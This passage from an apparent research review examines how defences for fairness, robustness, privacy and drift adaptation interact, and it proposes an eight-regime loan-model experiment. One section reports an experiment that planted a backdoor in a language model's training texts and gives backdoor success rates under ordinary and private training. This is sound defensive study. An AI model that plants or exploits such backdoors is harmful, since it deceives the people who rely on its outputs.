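Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, try to explain why a defence against one risk affects others. They propose two underlying causes, overfitting and memorization. They measure overfitting as the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorization concerns a single record:

memorization = P(correct when trained with the record) − P(correct when trained without it).

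If a loan model classifies an unusual applicant correctly 95% of the time when her record is in the training data and 40% of the time when it is not, the memorization of her record is 0.55.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that connect defences to risks, such as the number of rare cases and the distance between training records and the decision boundary. Fairness methods tend to move records closer to the boundary, where they are easier to attack, so the framework suggests that fairness makes evasion easier. Tran and colleagues found this effect, but in Rivas and Frank's experiment the parity budget slightly reduced the attack success rate. The framework's predictions therefore still need testing in each case.

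The framework's eight risks do not include drift. The closest factor is how much a model relies on stable features, whose link to the label holds when the data changes. Duddu and colleagues associate both adversarial training and group fairness with greater reliance on stable features, which would suggest that both help under drift. But Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features.

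Their measure of overfitting also cannot separate overfitting from drift. Suppose a loan model is 82% accurate on its training data, 81% accurate on other applicants from the same year and 70% accurate on next year's. The accuracy gap between the training data and next year's applicants is 12 points, but only 1 point of it existed before the data changed.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing such interactions. It surveys 11 earlier libraries and finds none that could test how a defence affects risks it was not designed for. The library includes PGD, adversarial training, adversarial debiasing and the usual group fairness measures, so a researcher could use it to study fairness and robustness together, but it has no module for drift.

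One of their experiments shows why a single setting can mislead. They trained a language model on 67,349 short texts, having planted a backdoor in some of them, and then repeated the training with a privacy method that limits each record's influence. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in percent.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 2.0 |
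| 673 | 99.95 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 98.6 |

Privacy would appear to protect against backdoors in a test with 67 poisoned records but to do almost nothing in a test with 3,367. The interactions between fairness, robustness and drift adaptation could depend just as much on the strength of each method and each attack.

Cresswell examines every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, and gives examples of harm in both directions for all ten pairs. Because he found these while considering only a few methods for each property, he infers that harmful interactions are common. However, one example per direction shows only that harm is possible.

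Cresswell asks for benchmarks that measure many properties at once, publication venues that allow longer papers, and proofs of which goals are incompatible. He also suggests a searchable register of known interactions. He wants researchers to consider a model's whole life, including monitoring after deployment, but none of the pairs of properties he discusses includes drift.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured such side effects in 32 language models with defences for safety, fairness or privacy. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant effect on a risk that the defence did not target, and most of these effects were harmful. In four cases, they also gave the original model a similar amount of ordinary training. This did not reproduce the harm, so the defences themselves seem to have contributed to it, not just the extra training.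 This study did not cover drift either.

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, does include shift. He proposes a single measure of bias,

I(Ŷ; A | Y),

which is how much the prediction Ŷ reveals about an attribute A among cases with the same label Y. If A is sex, the measure is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. If A is the background of a photograph, it measures reliance on a spurious feature. If A is the year of an application, it could measure whether the model treats good payers differently from one year to the next. But the measure has no obvious place for an attacker, who chooses a different change for each input after studying the model.

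Mehta reports that problems with similar values of this measure have similar worst-group accuracy, but his figures don't fully support this. He puts the difference between CelebA and Adult Income at 3.7 points, but his results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. The 3.7-point figure may come from another training method.

### Why the combination is rare

Mehta attributes the rarity of joint studies to separate research communities that describe their problems in incompatible ways. This is only partly true of fairness and robustness, since a single workshop on trustworthy language processing accepted six papers on fairness and five on robustness in 2024, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026). Drift is more isolated, and most frameworks for interactions leave it out. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026)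 cites earlier work that names robustness, fairness and privacy, but not drift, as the three dominant dimensions of trustworthiness.

The usual tests are also hard to combine. Drift researchers test a model on new data and then train it on that data, so the model keeps changing, while robustness researchers usually attack a finished model on a fixed test set. Fairness researchers need enough people in each group, so they tend to pool the data. For example, *Face4FairShifts* (2025) provides face images from several visual domains, labeled with protected attributes, but its fairness test ignores the domains so that shift doesn't affect the result.

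Few datasets have dates, protected attributes and a realistic attack model. The table compares the main candidates.

| Data | Dates | Protected groups | Realistic attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | No | Yes | No |
| Folktables census data | Yes | Yes | No, because survey answers do not decide a loan |
| US mortgage applications | Yes | Yes | Not included, but applicants can misstate income |
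| Bank Account Fraud | Yes | Yes | Not included, but fraudsters can falsify applications |
| Android apps | Yes | No | Yes, changes must keep the app working |
| TabularBench | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, changes must respect limits on the data |

Researchers can add a later period to Adult Income by testing on Folktables data, as Grari and colleagues did, but this still leaves no realistic attacker. The mortgage and fraud data come closest to having all three, but someone would have to specify which entries an applicant can falsify, by how much, and which entries must stay consistent with each other. They could base these rules on TabularBench, a benchmark for attacks on tabular data.

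Both datasets have other weaknesses. The mortgage labels record only lenders' decisions, and model errors on the fraud data hardly rise over time. If researchers added drift to the fraud data, they would know exactly when it began and which group it affected, but the test would be less realistic.

Computing time is an obstacle for large models. Deniz and colleagues needed one to two days to test each language model and more than 2,000 hours of GPU time in total, even without training any of them. But computing time cannot explain the lack of studies on tabular data, where small models like those of Rivas and Frank are enough. The missing data and incompatible tests seem more important there.

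### The missing experiment

The basic experiment would be to train the same model in eight ways, with a fairness constraint, adversarial training and monthly updates each switched on or off.

| Fairness constraint | Adversarial training | Monthly updates | Examples of existing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The baseline in most studies |
| Yes | No | No | Tran and colleagues; Deho and colleagues |
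| No | Yes | No | Rivas and Frank; McFadden and colleagues |
| No | No | Yes | McFadden and colleagues; *Emerging algorithmic bias* |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rivas and Frank |
| Yes | No | Yes | Iosifidis and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues |
| No | Yes | Yes | McFadden and colleagues |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |

McFadden and colleagues have run the four regimes without a fairness constraint, but they used data about apps, which have no protected groups. The full experiment would repeat those four regimes on data about people and add the four with a fairness constraint.

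When a regime combines methods, each update should apply them together. If they are applied one after the other, the second can undo the first, as happened to Sun, Wu and colleagues. The experiment also needs a control in which the model trains for longer on old data, like the one Meng and colleagues used. Otherwise, the effect of new data could be confused with the effect of extra training.

Suppose the bank has eight months of data, uses the first three for training and tests on the other five. It updates the model after each of the first four test months and repeats every regime with ten random seeds, which gives 80 runs. Each month, it measures the true-positive and false-positive rates of men and women, first on honest applications and then on applications altered to fool the current model. The number of measured rates is

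80 runs × 5 months × 2 conditions × 2 groups × 2 rates = 3,200.

The bank should also test the updated models against attacks designed for the original model, because an update might leave an old weakness in place. Doing this for 40 runs in four months adds 40 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 640 rates, for a total of 3,840. The bank can use these rates and the number of people in each group who would repay to calculate accuracy, DPD, EOpp and the attack's effect on each.

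The four regimes without updates need one training run each, and the four with updates need five, so ten seeds require 240 runs. Half of them are adversarial. With ten PGD steps, each adversarial run takes roughly 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one, so the total is equivalent to about 1,440 ordinary runs. That is feasible for a small network but not for a large language model. If the bank also tried three fairness budgets and three attack strengths, the eight regimes would become 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.

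### Why pairwise results are not enough

Let F, R and U stand for the results with only fairness, only robustness and only updates, and FR, FU and RU for the results with two methods. If the three methods interact only in pairs, the result with all three is

FR + FU + RU − F − R − U + (result with none).

The three-way effect is any difference between this prediction and the actual result. The other seven regimes cannot show it because none of them combines all three methods.

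Fairness, adversarial training and updating can have a large combined effect even when no two of them cause a problem. Suppose a loan model can predict repayment with 80% accuracy from any one of occupation, working hours or length of credit history. The fairness constraint stops the model from using occupation, because it differs between men and women. Adversarial training stops it from using working hours, because applicants can easily misstate them. Updating stops it from using credit history, because the bank recently lent only to people with long histories, so the new records don't include repayments by anyone else. Any two of these restrictions leave the model one feature that is enough for 80% accuracy, but all three together leave it none.

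Any two of these methods leave the model with one useful feature, so accuracy stays at 80%. The formula therefore predicts 80 + 80 + 80 − 80 − 80 − 80 + 80 = 80% for all three. But using all three leaves the model with no useful feature, so the best it can do is approve everyone. That is right for only the 800 of 1,500 applicants who would repay, or 53%.

Measuring a smaller three-way effect would require a lot of data. In the earlier audit of 800 creditworthy applicants, the equal-opportunity difference had a standard error of about 3.6 points. The three-way effect combines eight such gaps. If the bank tested each regime on different applicants, the standard error of the three-way effect would be √8 × 3.6, or about 10 points, as large as the original gap between men and women. Testing every regime on the same applicants would usually reduce this error. Combining several months of data would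 too, if the effect did not change over time.
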